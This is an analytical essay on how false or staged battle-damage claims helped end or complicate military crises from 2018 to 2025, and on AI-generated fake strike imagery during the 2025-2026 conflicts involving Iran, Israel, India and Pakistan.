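On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Russia had forces in Syria. Trudolyubov recalls in *In Syria, Moscow Is Defending a Narrative, Not a Country* that a Russian general had set out plans to retaliate if American strikes harmed Russian servicemen, and that Russians were talking about a new Cuban missile crisis.

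The same day, Russia's defence ministry announced that Syrian air defences had shot down 71 of 103 missiles. RFE/RL's *Missile Dissonance* describes how Russian state media used this claim to present the attack as largely a failure. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing* (2018), Syria stopped none of the missiles and fired about 40 interceptors, most of them after the last missile had landed. If that is right, Syria fired fewer interceptors than the 71 missiles Russia said it had shot down.

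Outsiders could check only some of these claims. DFRLab's *#SyriaStrikes* (2018) reports that analysts matched the Pentagon's satellite images to the three sites, but the images could not show how many missiles Syria had intercepted elsewhere. A researcher also found that several videos of supposed interceptions came from other conflicts.

Russia's account made the attack sound much broader than the one the allies described, which could have made things worse. It listed eight targets, including Damascus International Airport and several military airfields. But Russia also said Syria had shot down every missile aimed at the airport and at three of the airfields, so Russians heard about a large attack that had mostly failed.

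Trump and the Pentagon publicly rejected Russia's claim that Syria had shot down US missiles (VOA, *Trump Dismisses Russia Claims Syria Successfully Shot Down US Missiles*, 2018), but they did not bomb Syria again to disprove it. Trudolyubov writes that the United States and Russia quickly moved to de-escalate, and that praise for Syria's air defences was one of the few comforting stories left for Russian television.

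The claim probably made Russia's restraint easier to explain at home, but it is unlikely to have caused that restraint. Russia had threatened to retaliate if its own servicemen were harmed, and it reported no such harm. American and Russian officers also used their usual channel for avoiding clashes before and after the strikes. Within Syria, however, the government soon resumed bombing rebel areas.

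### Balakot, February 2019

A flat denial helped India and Pakistan end an earlier crisis. In September 2016 India announced that its soldiers had carried out "surgical strikes" on militants across the line that divides Kashmir, and that it planned no more. According to the Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot*, Pakistan's military denied that the operation had happened, which left it with no attack to respond to. *Balakot Strikes*, from the Pakistani research centre CISS, similarly notes that the denial let India present the operation as a success at home.

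This worked less well in 2019. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India called the group's biggest training camp, near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India's official statement (Embassy of India, Cairo, 2019) said the strike had killed "a very large number" of militants. A senior official told reporters that about 300 had died, and the president of the ruling party later said more than 250.

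Pakistan could not deny that Indian jets had entered its airspace, so it said they had done no damage. It still sent its own aircraft across the Line of Control the next day. It said it chose non-military targets and avoided loss of life, but in the air battle that followed, India lost a jet and Pakistan captured the pilot. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) reports that Pakistan also called a meeting of its nuclear commanders amid rumours that India was threatening a missile attack. Pakistan returned the pilot after 48 hours, foreign governments mediated quietly, and both countries claimed victory.

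India's claim of 300 dead did not prevent another round of fighting or rule out the rumoured third. The claim may have helped later, because a government that had already announced a great success could more easily accept the loss of a jet, but the return of the pilot seems at least as important.

The satellite evidence came after the danger had passed. *Satellite images show buildings still standing at Indian bombing site* (Howell, Doyle and Scarr, 2019) included high-resolution pictures taken by Planet Labs on 4 March. They show at least six buildings standing, with no holes in their roofs and no scorch marks. Two specialists said that bombs of the size India had reportedly used would have left obvious damage. Villagers showed Reuters reporters four craters and some splintered pines, and one villager said that no people had died.

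India's government did not reply to questions about the images. When opposition politicians asked for proof, Prime Minister Narendra Modi accused them of helping the country's enemies. Pakistan had good reason to show people an undamaged school, but it kept reporters away. The Quint's *Reuters Team Prevented Access to Airstrike Site Multiple Times* reports three refusals in nine days. The refusals gave Indians who wanted to believe the claim a reason to keep doubting the images.

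The two victory claims may also have made later conflict more likely. The Stimson Center's article describes how India concluded that it could use air power against Pakistan without losing control of events, while Pakistan concluded that its reply had restored deterrence. These conclusions can't both be entirely right, and the two countries fought again in 2025. Carson sees a similar risk in secret wars, because a government that expects its rival to keep quiet has less reason to stay out of one.

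### Avivim, September 2019

On 1 September 2019 Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, fired two or three anti-tank missiles at an Israeli army base and a military vehicle near the village of Avivim to avenge two members Israel had killed in Syria a week earlier. Minutes later an Israeli helicopter landed, and medics loaded a soldier aboard on a stretcher. Television crews filmed paramedics moving him to an ambulance in Haifa.

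No one was wounded. Israel wanted to convince Hezbollah that it had caused casualties so that it would cease fire, according to an agency account in iNFOnews' *Reports*. Hezbollah announced that it had destroyed a vehicle and killed or wounded those inside. Israel fired about 100 artillery shells into southern Lebanon. According to Ynet, the Israeli army announced that it had no casualties only after Hezbollah had declared success, and Hezbollah said the event was over on its side.

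A minister nearly gave the trick away. The Times of Israel's *No fatalities, mercifully, though truth is a casualty* (2019) recounts that Yoav Gallant said too early that nobody was hurt, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu hurriedly told ministers to keep quiet a little longer. The army's spokesman, Ronen Manelis, later admitted the trick at a conference. The Times of Israel's *IDF spokesman boasts staged ‘rescue’ of troops duped Hezbollah* quotes him as saying that for two hours Hezbollah's leader had not understood what was happening.

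Of the five cases, this is the clearest attempt to end a fight by faking damage. It is also the closest to a synthetic damage claim, although the film was real and only the scene was staged. It supports the idea that a state has more reason to fake its own losses than its enemy's. It is less certain that the deception worked. The main witness is the officer who ran it, and he had a reason to take credit. Hezbollah also stayed calm after learning that it had hit nobody. Either the two hours were enough to get past the dangerous moment, or Hezbollah only wanted to be seen responding and would have stopped anyway.

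Some Lebanese did not believe Israel's claim that it had staged the casualties. Amal Saad, a scholar of Hezbollah, told The National (*Did Israel stage its Hezbollah border attack casualties?*) that Israel might have invented the claim to save face. Hezbollah's supporters could therefore keep believing that the missiles had hurt someone, while Israelis could take satisfaction in having fooled them.

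### Al-Asad, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who ran Iran's military operations abroad. Five days later Iran fired 16 missiles at Al-Asad, an air base in Iraq that housed about 2,000 American troops. Iran had warned the Iraqi government. The Washington Institute's view is that Iran probably assumed the Americans would hear of the warning.

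After Iran fired missiles at Iraqi bases in 2020, Iranian state media claimed that at least 80 Americans had died, but nobody had. Iran's foreign minister said that his country had "concluded" its proportionate measures, and Trump said that Iran appeared to be standing down. PBS NewsHour's *After missile strikes on Iraqi bases* reports that senior American officials believed Iran had calibrated the strikes to avoid casualties. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) judged that the attack might let Iran's leaders save face without provoking Trump.

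The American account was wrong too. Trump first said that no troops had been injured, and later called the reported injuries "headaches". The Pentagon had counted 34 traumatic brain injuries by late January and 109 by 10 February. The later count was more than 5% of the Americans on the base, according to *Number of Troops Diagnosed with TBI After Iran Missile Attack Rises* (2020).

DW's *Pentagon admits 109 brain injuries in Iran attack* (2020) calls the early playing down of injuries an apparent attempt to defuse tensions. But the government may not have known of any injuries when it said "no casualties" on the first morning. The military said that soldiers had not reported symptoms straight away and that some cases came to light days later, according to WHYY's *Iran launches missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar and Iraq*. The later description of the injuries as "headaches" is harder to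 excuse, because the government knew about them by then.

The delay helped, whatever the motive, because Americans learned of the injuries gradually over a month, after both governments had said they were finished. If the Pentagon had announced 109 brain injuries on the first day, Trump would have found it harder to say that all was well, though he might still have chosen not to retaliate.

The late figures also damaged US credibility somewhat. A discussion-forum post, *Iranian retaliatory missile attack hurt at least 110 US soldiers*, compared Iran's claim of 80 dead with the American claim of no injuries and concluded that Iran's was closer to the truth. This was too favorable to Iran's claim, since nobody died, but some people will start to believe a government's enemy after the government has corrected itself several times.

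### Al Udeid, June 2025

Iran attacked Al Udeid in reply to the American bombing of its nuclear sites. Its Supreme National Security Council said Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, which was 14, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*. Qatar said the base had already been evacuated.

Trump thanked Iran for the "early notice" of its strike on a U.S. base and called the response "very weak" (CBS News, *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*). Two days later he told reporters that the Iranians had asked whether one o'clock would suit him and that he had said it was fine (The Washington Times, 2025). Trump is the only source for that exchange, and it suited him to look in control. *How Trump took advantage of Iran’s face-saving retaliation strategy* (DePetris, 2025) also describes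 the strike as highly choreographed and more symbolic than threatening.

The American account was too favourable. CENTCOM announced in *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) that Patriot batteries had defeated the attack. Trump said they had shot down 13 missiles and let the last one go because it posed no threat, according to Scripps News's *Trump says Iran warned US before missile attack* (2025). That evening the Institute for the Study of War concluded in its *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) that the attack had done no damage.

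Eighteen days later, Associated Press' *Iran hit dome on US air base in Qatar in June attack* (2025) used satellite images to show that a missile had hit a dome housing secure communications equipment. The Pentagon confirmed the hit within hours. Another version of the story, Associated Press' *Iran's Attack On Qatar Air Base Hit Geodesic Dome*, puts the cost of the satellite terminal inside at $15 million and reports that the Pentagon considered the damage minimal.

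Iran's warning before the strike on Al Udeid did more to stop the fighting than its boast afterward. The warning kept people out of the way and showed the United States in advance that Iran wanted the exchange to end. The boast and the American understatement then let each government tell its citizens that it had come out ahead. The United States and Iran were at war again within a year, but neither side's account of the strike seems to have been the reason.

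### When a false claim calms a crisis

| Case | Doubtful claim | What the evidence shows | Opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2018 | Syria shot down 71 missiles | The three American target sites were hit | Denied it, no further strikes |
| Balakot, 2019 | India killed about 300 militants | Buildings intact, no sign of deaths | Denied it and sent its own aircraft |
| Avivim, 2019 | Hezbollah killed or wounded Israeli soldiers | Israel staged the evacuation | Fired shells, then denied casualties |
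| Al-Asad, 2020 | Iran killed 80 Americans | No deaths, at least 109 brain injuries | Said nobody was hurt, no retaliation |
| Al Udeid, 2025 | Iran's attack was devastating | One dome hit, no casualties | Called it very weak, no retaliation |

None of these strikes is known to have killed anyone. This is probably the most important condition, but it also makes the cases hard to interpret, because a government that has lost nobody has little reason to retaliate, whatever its enemy says. All five cases also involved a doubtful claim, so separating the effect of the claims from the effect of the lack of deaths would require comparing them with similar strikes about which nobody made such a claim.

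The opponent also has to be willing to leave the claim standing without using force to disprove it. Unlike in Carson's cases, it does not have to stay silent. Every government that faced such a boast contradicted it, often rudely, but did not use force to prove it false. Trump could call Iran's attack feeble without retaliating because Americans could see for themselves that no Americans had been killed.

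Both stories can survive only if each public mainly believes its own government. In January 2020, Iranians who trusted state television and Americans who trusted the Pentagon could both be satisfied, but only because few people in either country believed the other side's version. Pakistan's position in 2019 was harder because its citizens knew that Indian jets had crossed the border, and the lack of damage to the school did not make up for that.

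Private contact also helps. Iran's warnings and the communication line between American and Russian officers let each government judge the other's intentions without relying on public statements. At Avivim, Israel achieved something similar by deceiving Hezbollah, which is riskier because it fails if anyone discovers the deception too soon.

### Whether a forged image would do the same

A forged image could make a face-saving claim more convincing. Iranian television could have illustrated its claim of 80 dead with generated footage of a burning barracks, and Israel could now generate footage of an evacuation instead of staging one with a helicopter. An image seen only by its intended audience might calm a crisis better than words alone.

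But images cross borders easily. In autumn 2024, people on X and Facebook shared a picture of four Israeli soldiers whom Hezbollah had supposedly captured. Full Fact's *Image supposedly showing Israeli soldiers taken prisoner by Hezbollah almost certainly AI-generated* found mistakes in the soldiers' feet and in a weapon. The captions were in English, and people in Israel could see the picture as easily as people in Lebanon.

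The earlier example shows why this matters. The attacker's citizens want 20 enemy dead, and the opponent will retaliate for more than five. Suppose that the strike killed nobody, and that each public reacts to the number of deaths claimed multiplied by the probability it gives to the claim. Let c be the number claimed, h the belief at home and f the belief in the opponent's country. The claim calms the crisis if

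c × h ≥ 20 and c × f ≤ 5.

A claim of c deaths can meet both conditions only if belief at home (h) is at least four times belief abroad (f). With a spoken claim on state television, belief might be 50% at home and 5% abroad. A claim of 80 dead then counts as 40 at home and 4 abroad, so both publics are content. If a forged video raises belief to 80% at home and 30% abroad, the same claim counts as 64 and 24, and the opponent's citizens demand revenge. The attacker could cut the claim to 25 dead, the least its own citizens will accept, but this still counts as 7.5 abroad, above the limit of 5.

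The opponent's government knows that its soldiers are alive, but it may no longer be free to ignore the claim. In Carson's terms, the forgery has moved an event that never took place to the front of the stage. The government can broadcast live pictures from the intact base. If belief in the claim then falls back to 5% among its own citizens while half of the attacker's citizens still trust the video, the claim again helps both states stop. But if the broadcast convinces everyone, the attacker's citizens learn that their government has not avenged anyone, and they may want it to try again.

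The effect of a fake image also depends on who made it. A government that invents a success can choose when to announce it and say in the same statement that it has finished, as Iran's foreign minister did in 2020. An anonymous forger can post a picture of burning barracks at any time, even after both governments have agreed to stop. Israel ended its deception after two hours, which is much harder to do when strangers are still sharing a picture.

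### When outsiders expose the claim

Exposing the claims did not restart the fighting in any of these cases, although it should have if face-saving claims depend on people believing them. The Balakot images, the brain injury figures and the picture of the dome all appeared after the exchange had ended, so a government would have had to start a new crisis to act on them.

The exposures also embarrassed different sides. The Balakot images embarrassed the attacker, and Indian voters could in principle have demanded a second, more successful raid. Modi instead turned the argument into one about loyalty to the army shortly before an election. The image of the dome embarrassed the side that had been hit. It gave Iran's boast some belated support, so it was unlikely to make Iran want to attack again. Survey experiments are needed to measure how strongly citizens react to such pictures, because a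 government's silence doesn't show how much pressure it was under.

Avivim is the only case in which the false claim was exposed within a day, and it ended without further escalation. But Hezbollah had already declared success and could dismiss the Israeli version as an excuse. Exposure before that declaration would have been a harder test of whether the fighting would stop, which is presumably why Netanyahu wanted his ministers to keep quiet.

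Faster satellite pictures would expose false damage claims while leaders are still deciding what to do. A picture published on the first evening could show the attacked country's citizens that their barracks is intact and the attacker's citizens that their missiles missed. This complicates the usual case for open imagery. When Planet Labs withheld its pictures of the Gulf in 2026, it made forgeries harder to disprove, but it may also have protected claims that were helping governments to hold back.

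These claims become less believable with repeated use, even if no single exposure does much harm. Al-Monitor's *IDF spokesman's deceit about effects of Hezbollah attack costs Israel credibility* (2019) argued that the Avivim trick had damaged the army's credibility. If Hezbollah now suspects that Israel stages its casualties, it may keep firing after it has caused real ones.

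## Fabricated and disputed strike evidence in the wars of 2025 and 2026

When Iranian state media claimed in 2020 that Iran had killed 80 Americans at Al-Asad, people mostly had to take their word for it. By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, anyone with a phone could make fake images to support such a claim, and many people did. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist on the BBC's fact-checking team, thought on 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes.

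This war has so far produced no example of fabricated damage pushing a government into a mistake, which suggests that this does not happen easily. The nearest case is a video that led President Trump to call a general and ask whether an American aircraft carrier was on fire. There is thinner evidence from the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, from the fighting between India and Pakistan that May, and from a Russian claim in December 2025 that drones had attacked a residence of President Putin.

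### How many fakes, and whom they favoured

New York Times reporters Thompson and Cardia (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war from its first two weeks. They counted each fake once, however often it was reposted. Many showed damage, such as explosions in Tel Aviv or missiles and torpedoes hitting American warships. Others showed Iranians mourning their dead or soldiers protesting against the war.

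The total is a minimum, because the reporters could count only the fakes they found and recognised. People also shared fakes in private messaging apps, where outsiders can't count views. The total also excludes real film with a false caption. *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026) reported that supporters of both sides posted old footage and clips from video games in the first days of the war.

The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites research by Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts, which found that most of the AI fakes favoured Iran. In the same article, Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, says the aim was to exaggerate Iran's strength and the harm to America's allies. This is plausible because Iran probably had less real footage to show, while the United States had plenty of real strikes to film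 and the White House was combining that footage with clips from *Top Gun*.

Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) counts more than 37,000 items and 145 million views in the pro-Iranian campaign between 28 February and 7 March, with nearly three-quarters of the views on TikTok. But it describes the items in one place as generated or manipulated and in another as content promoting Iran's narrative, which could include sincere posts by Iran's supporters. Content from fake accounts drew about 18 million of the views, or an eighth. Cyabra was looking only for a pro-Iranian campaign, so its count doesn't measure how much fakery favoured the other side. Blue Square Alliance notes that Cyabra is an Israeli company, which is another reason to want an independent count.

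It is often unclear who made the fakes. Cyabra describes a TikTok account that had been dormant for months, started posting when the war began and drew 3.3 million views with 44 posts. The account claimed to be in Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed it in Iran. Some of its captions seem to have included the instructions its owner had typed into the video generator. PolitiFact reports that researchers at the Media Forensics Hub linked about 60 accounts to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's regime. According to a Clemson University study that The Jerusalem Post describes, some such accounts had been campaigning for Scottish independence but switched to the war within a day of the first strikes, and some of them posted a generated image of a destroyed American base.

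Other forgers may only have wanted money. X pays users according to how many people see their posts, which Brookings says rewards sensational content. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, examined two networks of about 20 X accounts each in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). Several Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from one network, but ISD found no further evidence that a state was behind either, and could not tell whether the owners wanted money or influence. A provocateur would have had a reason to keep fakes rare, but they became very common very quickly. That looks more like the work of people who wanted money, or of a state that cared more about volume than about being believed.

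### The radar in Qatar

On the first day of the war, the Revolutionary Guards said they had "completely destroyed" an American early-warning radar in Qatar, according to Shafaq News' *Washington dismisses IRGC reports of naval attack claims* (2026). Lead Stories fact-checker Sarah Thompson (2026) records in *Fact Check* that the Tehran Times posted about it that day without a picture. The newspaper published before-and-after satellite images soon afterwards.

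The "before" image was genuine but showed the wrong country. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), it matches a Google Earth picture of the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Someone used AI to turn that picture into the "after" image. Buildings changed shape between the two images, and the rubble repeated in patterns that a real explosion would not leave. Chopra reported that a row of parked cars sat in exactly the same places after the supposed blast as a year earlier. The newspaper's post drew more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages took the total into the millions.

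Iran's real strikes on that base destroyed two large radar domes or satellite terminals and half a warehouse complex, according to The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Reveals Drone Strike Damage at US Navy Base in Bahrain* (2026). At least one of the weapons was a slow drone that costs about $35,000.

Iran had also hit the radar in Qatar. The analyst Sam Lair studied a satellite image from 3 March for ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026) and found debris from the radar's northeastern face and water left by firefighters. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* dates the damage to the first day and says it affected at least one of the radar's three faces. Photographs taken from the ground in April showed burnt components and wiring, but The Aviationist (2026) could not tell whether the radar was beyond repair. The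 radar cost about $1.1 billion and appears to be the only one of its type in the region.

The newspaper's claim was partly true, but the picture it posted as evidence was fake. A newspaper close to the Iranian state would presumably have posted a triumphant picture whether or not the missile had hit. The fake is therefore about as likely in either case, and we learn almost nothing about the radar by exposing it. But someone who read only that the picture was fake could easily have wrongly concluded that the radar was unharmed. Fact-checkers can cause this mistake without writing anything untrue. DW avoided it by reporting the real damage in Bahrain alongside the forgery.

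This fake seems unlikely to have changed a government's decision. The United States could inspect its own bases, and Iran's forces apparently had genuine satellite images of what they had hit. The picture could mislead the public, and perhaps governments without satellites over the Gulf, but the Guards had already announced that the radar was gone.

Other fakes also grew around real attacks.

| What the fake showed | What had happened |
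|---|---|
| A wrecked American radar "in Qatar" | Iran damaged a radar in Qatar, and other equipment at the Bahrain base in the picture |
| Burning oil fields in Qatar | Iranian missiles targeted Qatar's gas facilities |
| An American aircraft carrier on fire | Iran fired missiles at the carrier, and they missed |
| The gates of a Tehran prison blown neatly open, June 2025 | Israel bombed the prison, killing and injuring prisoners, visitors and people nearby |

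Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded a publication on digital deception, thinks AI images mislead people most when they appear next to real material. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), he says people who could spot a fake if they stopped to look mostly scroll past it and keep the impression it gave them.

The prison video differs from the rest because it made a strike look less deadly than it was. Israel's foreign minister posted it on 23 June 2025, after Israel bombed Evin prison, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, judge that it was probably AI-generated, partly because it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. The video reached social media within an hour of the strike, and the BBC and Sky News shared it. If the video had any effect on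 the demand for revenge, it probably reduced that demand among people who believed the footage, since it showed a broken gate and no dead visitors.

The fakes about painted aircraft denied that a strike had succeeded. Pro-Iranian accounts began posting them soon after the US military released film of its strikes on Iranian warplanes on 1 March, and Cyabra found one video with 2.1 million views. Iranians who believed the video would have seen less to avenge. It would also have given American commanders a reason to bomb the airfield again if they had believed it, but they had much better sources than TikTok.

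Some doctored pictures reached people through channels they normally trust. An agency called SalamPix supplied photographs of the war that entered German image databases through a French agency, and Der Spiegel and other outlets used them. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without saying where they came from. DW reports that the largest Dutch news agency removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran. Through such channels, a stranger's forgery could gain the authority that false reports had in 1944 and 1967. As far as anyone knows, these pictures reached newspapers but not an intelligence service.

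### The burning carrier

The claim that Iran had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln began with the Revolutionary Guards, who said at the start of March that they had attacked the ship with ballistic missiles. Videos of a burning carrier then spread. Tuquero (2026) examined them for PolitiFact in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*. In one, the aircraft had impossible shapes and the deck markings did not match photographs of the real ship. Another dated from June 2025 and may have come from a video game. By midday on 2 March, a post on X saying that Iran had sunk the carrier had 8 million views.

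On 1 March, US Central Command denied Iran's claim that its missiles had hit the carrier Lincoln, saying that the ship was still launching aircraft and that "the missiles launched didn't even come close". Iran repeated the claim on 14 March, when a spokesman for its armed forces said that the carrier had been "neutralized".

Two days later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), Trump told reporters that he had called a general about the footage and asked why the Abraham Lincoln looked as if it was burning down. The general told him that it wasn't, and that "not a bullet was ever fired at it". Trump called this his "first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

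If the story is true, a fake damage claim reached a head of state during a war, he took it seriously enough to ask about it, and one telephone call corrected it. That would be evidence that leaders sometimes take pictures from unknown sources seriously, and that checking works, at least when the leader asks someone who knows the answer.

Trump is the only source for the call, and his account is imprecise. Central Command itself said Iran had fired missiles at the carrier, so the general either did not use those words or was wrong. Trump did not say which video he had seen or when. If he called after 1 March, he either had not heard his own military's public denial or was not convinced by it. He also did not say that he had considered ordering anything. Nobody outside the White House knows what he would have done if the general had been hard to reach. Leaders are also more likely to talk about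 fakes they recognized than about fakes that fooled them.

The claim was also about the easiest kind for an American president to check, because the ship was American and had thousands of people aboard. Robert Farley, a national security specialist at the University of Kentucky, told PolitiFact that the crew and people on nearby vessels would have seen any such attack. A president could not have settled in one call whether an ally's ship was burning or whether a raid had destroyed an enemy's radar. King Hussein also had a general to ask in June 1967, but that general was relaying the false report.

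In 2020, Iran boasted of heavy American losses and declared itself finished. Its later claim to have crippled a carrier would have given it an even better reason to stop, but it kept firing after the announcement. The claim was not enough to end the attacks without a government that wanted to stop.

### What the United States denied, and what it left alone

American officials quickly answered false claims about ships and aircraft. On the first day they dismissed reports of 200 American casualties. Central Command later denied that Iran had hit two destroyers, according to L'Orient Today's *US military denies reports of Iranian strikes on its warships*. It also denied that Iran had destroyed three F-35 fighters in Jordan, according to Rudaw. Airforce Technology quotes the command as complaining that people had repeatedly spread lies about downed American aircraft "using fake or misleading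 imagery".

Some of the claims were true. Iran did shoot down an American F-15 on 3 April. Anyone who had learned from the earlier denials to disbelieve reports of downed jets would have wrongly dismissed this one. Graphika (2026), a firm that tracks online influence campaigns, found that exaggerated claims of further losses spread after the shootdown, with images that were probably AI-generated.

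The United States said much less about real damage to its bases. When ABC News asked about the radars, a defence official replied that the Pentagon does not discuss possible battle damage assessments. Newsday reported that the Navy had given no clear account of the damage at its headquarters in Bahrain. But when Iran claimed later in the war to have damaged the same headquarters in a new attack, CENTCOM called the claim false.

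If a government denies false claims but stays silent about true ones, its silence is evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Iran's claimed hits are real, and that the United States denies 90% of the false claims within a day and never denies a true one. Out of 100 claims, 55 would go undenied after a day, and 50 of those would be true, so an Iranian officer could be 91% sure that an undenied hit was real. If the United States denied only half of the false claims, the officer could be 67% sure.

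Governments are usually advised to rebut fakes fast. Quick denials protect the public from a false story about a burning carrier, but they also reveal to the enemy which of its missiles hit. A government could avoid this by commenting on every claim or on none, but commenting on every claim would reveal its losses outright, and silence would leave the false story uncorrected. The leak may not matter much once the enemy has its own satellite pictures, and Iran seems to have had some.

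### Real events that people called fake

On 15 March, the day before he told the story about the general, Trump said that the "kamikaze boats" Iran had shown did not exist. But *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) notes that Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which Iranian boats packed with explosives appear to attack two fuel tankers. The attack killed at least one crew member.

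Trump also said that pictures of 250,000 people at a rally for Iran's new supreme leader were "totally AI generated" and that the event never took place. Reuters could not find a Western report with that figure, but Reuters and other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran. The next day Trump said that buildings shown burning in Israel, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had not been hit and that "it was all AI". Some of those pictures were certainly fake, but ABC News had a satellite image of smoke rising from a building at an air base in Saudi Arabia, and its reporters had verified damage at more than 25 places on seven bases in five countries.

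This looks like the liar's dividend, but Trump may have been sincere, since someone who has just learned that a convincing video was false might start to doubt everything. Outsiders cannot tell sincere doubt from a lie, but the two affect the risk of escalation quite differently. If a president believes that Iran has no explosive boats, he will underrate its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz and demand more than Iran will concede. If he knows about the boats but denies them in public, he may be giving himself room not to respond, and the denial can calm his own citizens.

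He also said that publications that spread the carrier story should face treason charges, although Reuters found that few Western outlets had picked it up. The day before, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war. Broadcasters who fear losing their licences may be slower to publish true reports of damage, which would leave the public more dependent on the government's account.

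The worst dispute over genuine evidence concerned an American strike that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was real (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Mahsa Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that the doubters relied on impressions, such as the light being too good. Others published analyses that looked technical and discredited authentic evidence, according to Tech Policy Press. AI-generated pictures of the victims were circulating at the same time, which made the doubts more plausible.

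Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false image or accusation only has to create an "interval of doubt", because people have already formed a view by the time the correction arrives. This may be too pessimistic about anger over a massacre, which builds over weeks, but a decision about the next strike may have to be made before any correction arrives.

Disbelief did more direct harm in the war of June 2025. Many Iranians had heard so many lies from their government that they assumed it was inventing civilian deaths, and did not think that American and Israeli strikes put them in danger. They also distrusted Israel's warnings to evacuate, and fake emergency alerts were circulating alongside the real ones. Although such disbelief gets people killed, it may also restrain a war, because a public that doubts reports of its own civilian deaths will presumably press less hard for retaliation.

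Experts could not always settle what was real. On 15 June 2025, Iranian state media released a video of an Israeli strike on a street in northern Tehran. Nobody disputes the strike or the casualties, but some members of a specialist group that checks suspected deepfakes found signs of AI in the video. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a leading expert on faked images, found no conclusive evidence of it. Alimardani and Gregory leave the case unresolved, partly because detection tools are limited and partly because the video was a recording of a security camera's screen.

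### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so a mistake about damage could have been far more dangerous in their four-day conflict. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck nine sites that it described as militant camps. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets, including three French-made Rafales, and later raised the total to six. India would not say whether it had lost any. Two American officials told Reuters on 8 May that a Chinese-made Pakistani fighter had shot down at least two.

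More fakes appeared while India kept silent. Both DW and Chopra mention manipulated satellite images from the conflict. The investigative group Bellingcat traced a doctored video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit losing two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets reported the video as real. On the night of 8 May, Indian television channels falsely announced that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Some of the footage people shared as proof showed a plane crash in Philadelphia.

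Both governments issued rebuttals. An Indian government fact-checking office posted corrections throughout the fighting. When Pakistan said that it had destroyed an S-400 air defence system at Adampur air base in northern India, Prime Minister Modi went there on 13 May and posed for photographs in front of an S-400 launcher. The photographs were better evidence than a statement, but one intact launcher can't prove that Pakistan had damaged nothing else.

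The Karachi story is the most interesting of these for the risk of escalation. A naval attack on Pakistan's largest port would have been a major escalation, and millions of Indians briefly believed that their country had carried one out. Pakistan could see that the port was intact, so it had no attack to retaliate for. The false report might still have done harm if Pakistan's commanders had read it as a sign of India's next move, as in the models where a message can affect decisions without deceiving anyone. There is no public evidence that they did.

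In the known accounts of the ceasefire on 10 May, fakes played no part. India had struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters, and Pakistan had struck back. CNN reported that Vice President Vance called Modi after the United States received alarming intelligence. Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, while India maintains that the two armies' operations chiefs arranged it directly.

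India's silence about its jets may have mattered more than any forgery. On 31 May, three weeks after the fighting ended, General Anil Chauhan, the head of India's armed forces, admitted that the country had lost aircraft. He did not say how many, but called Pakistan's figure of six "absolutely incorrect". Like the late count of brain injuries at Al-Asad, the admission came when nobody was deciding whether to retaliate. In August India's air force chief said that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan denied losing any and proposed that both countries open their inventories to independent inspectors. Inspections would have settled the matter but have not happened, so each public can still believe that its side won the air battle.

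A fake reached a senior minister, but only after the ceasefire. On 15 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called Pakistan's air force the king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that the front page carrying this claim was a forgery. Dar had no general he could call to verify it, and he may not have wanted to check a compliment.

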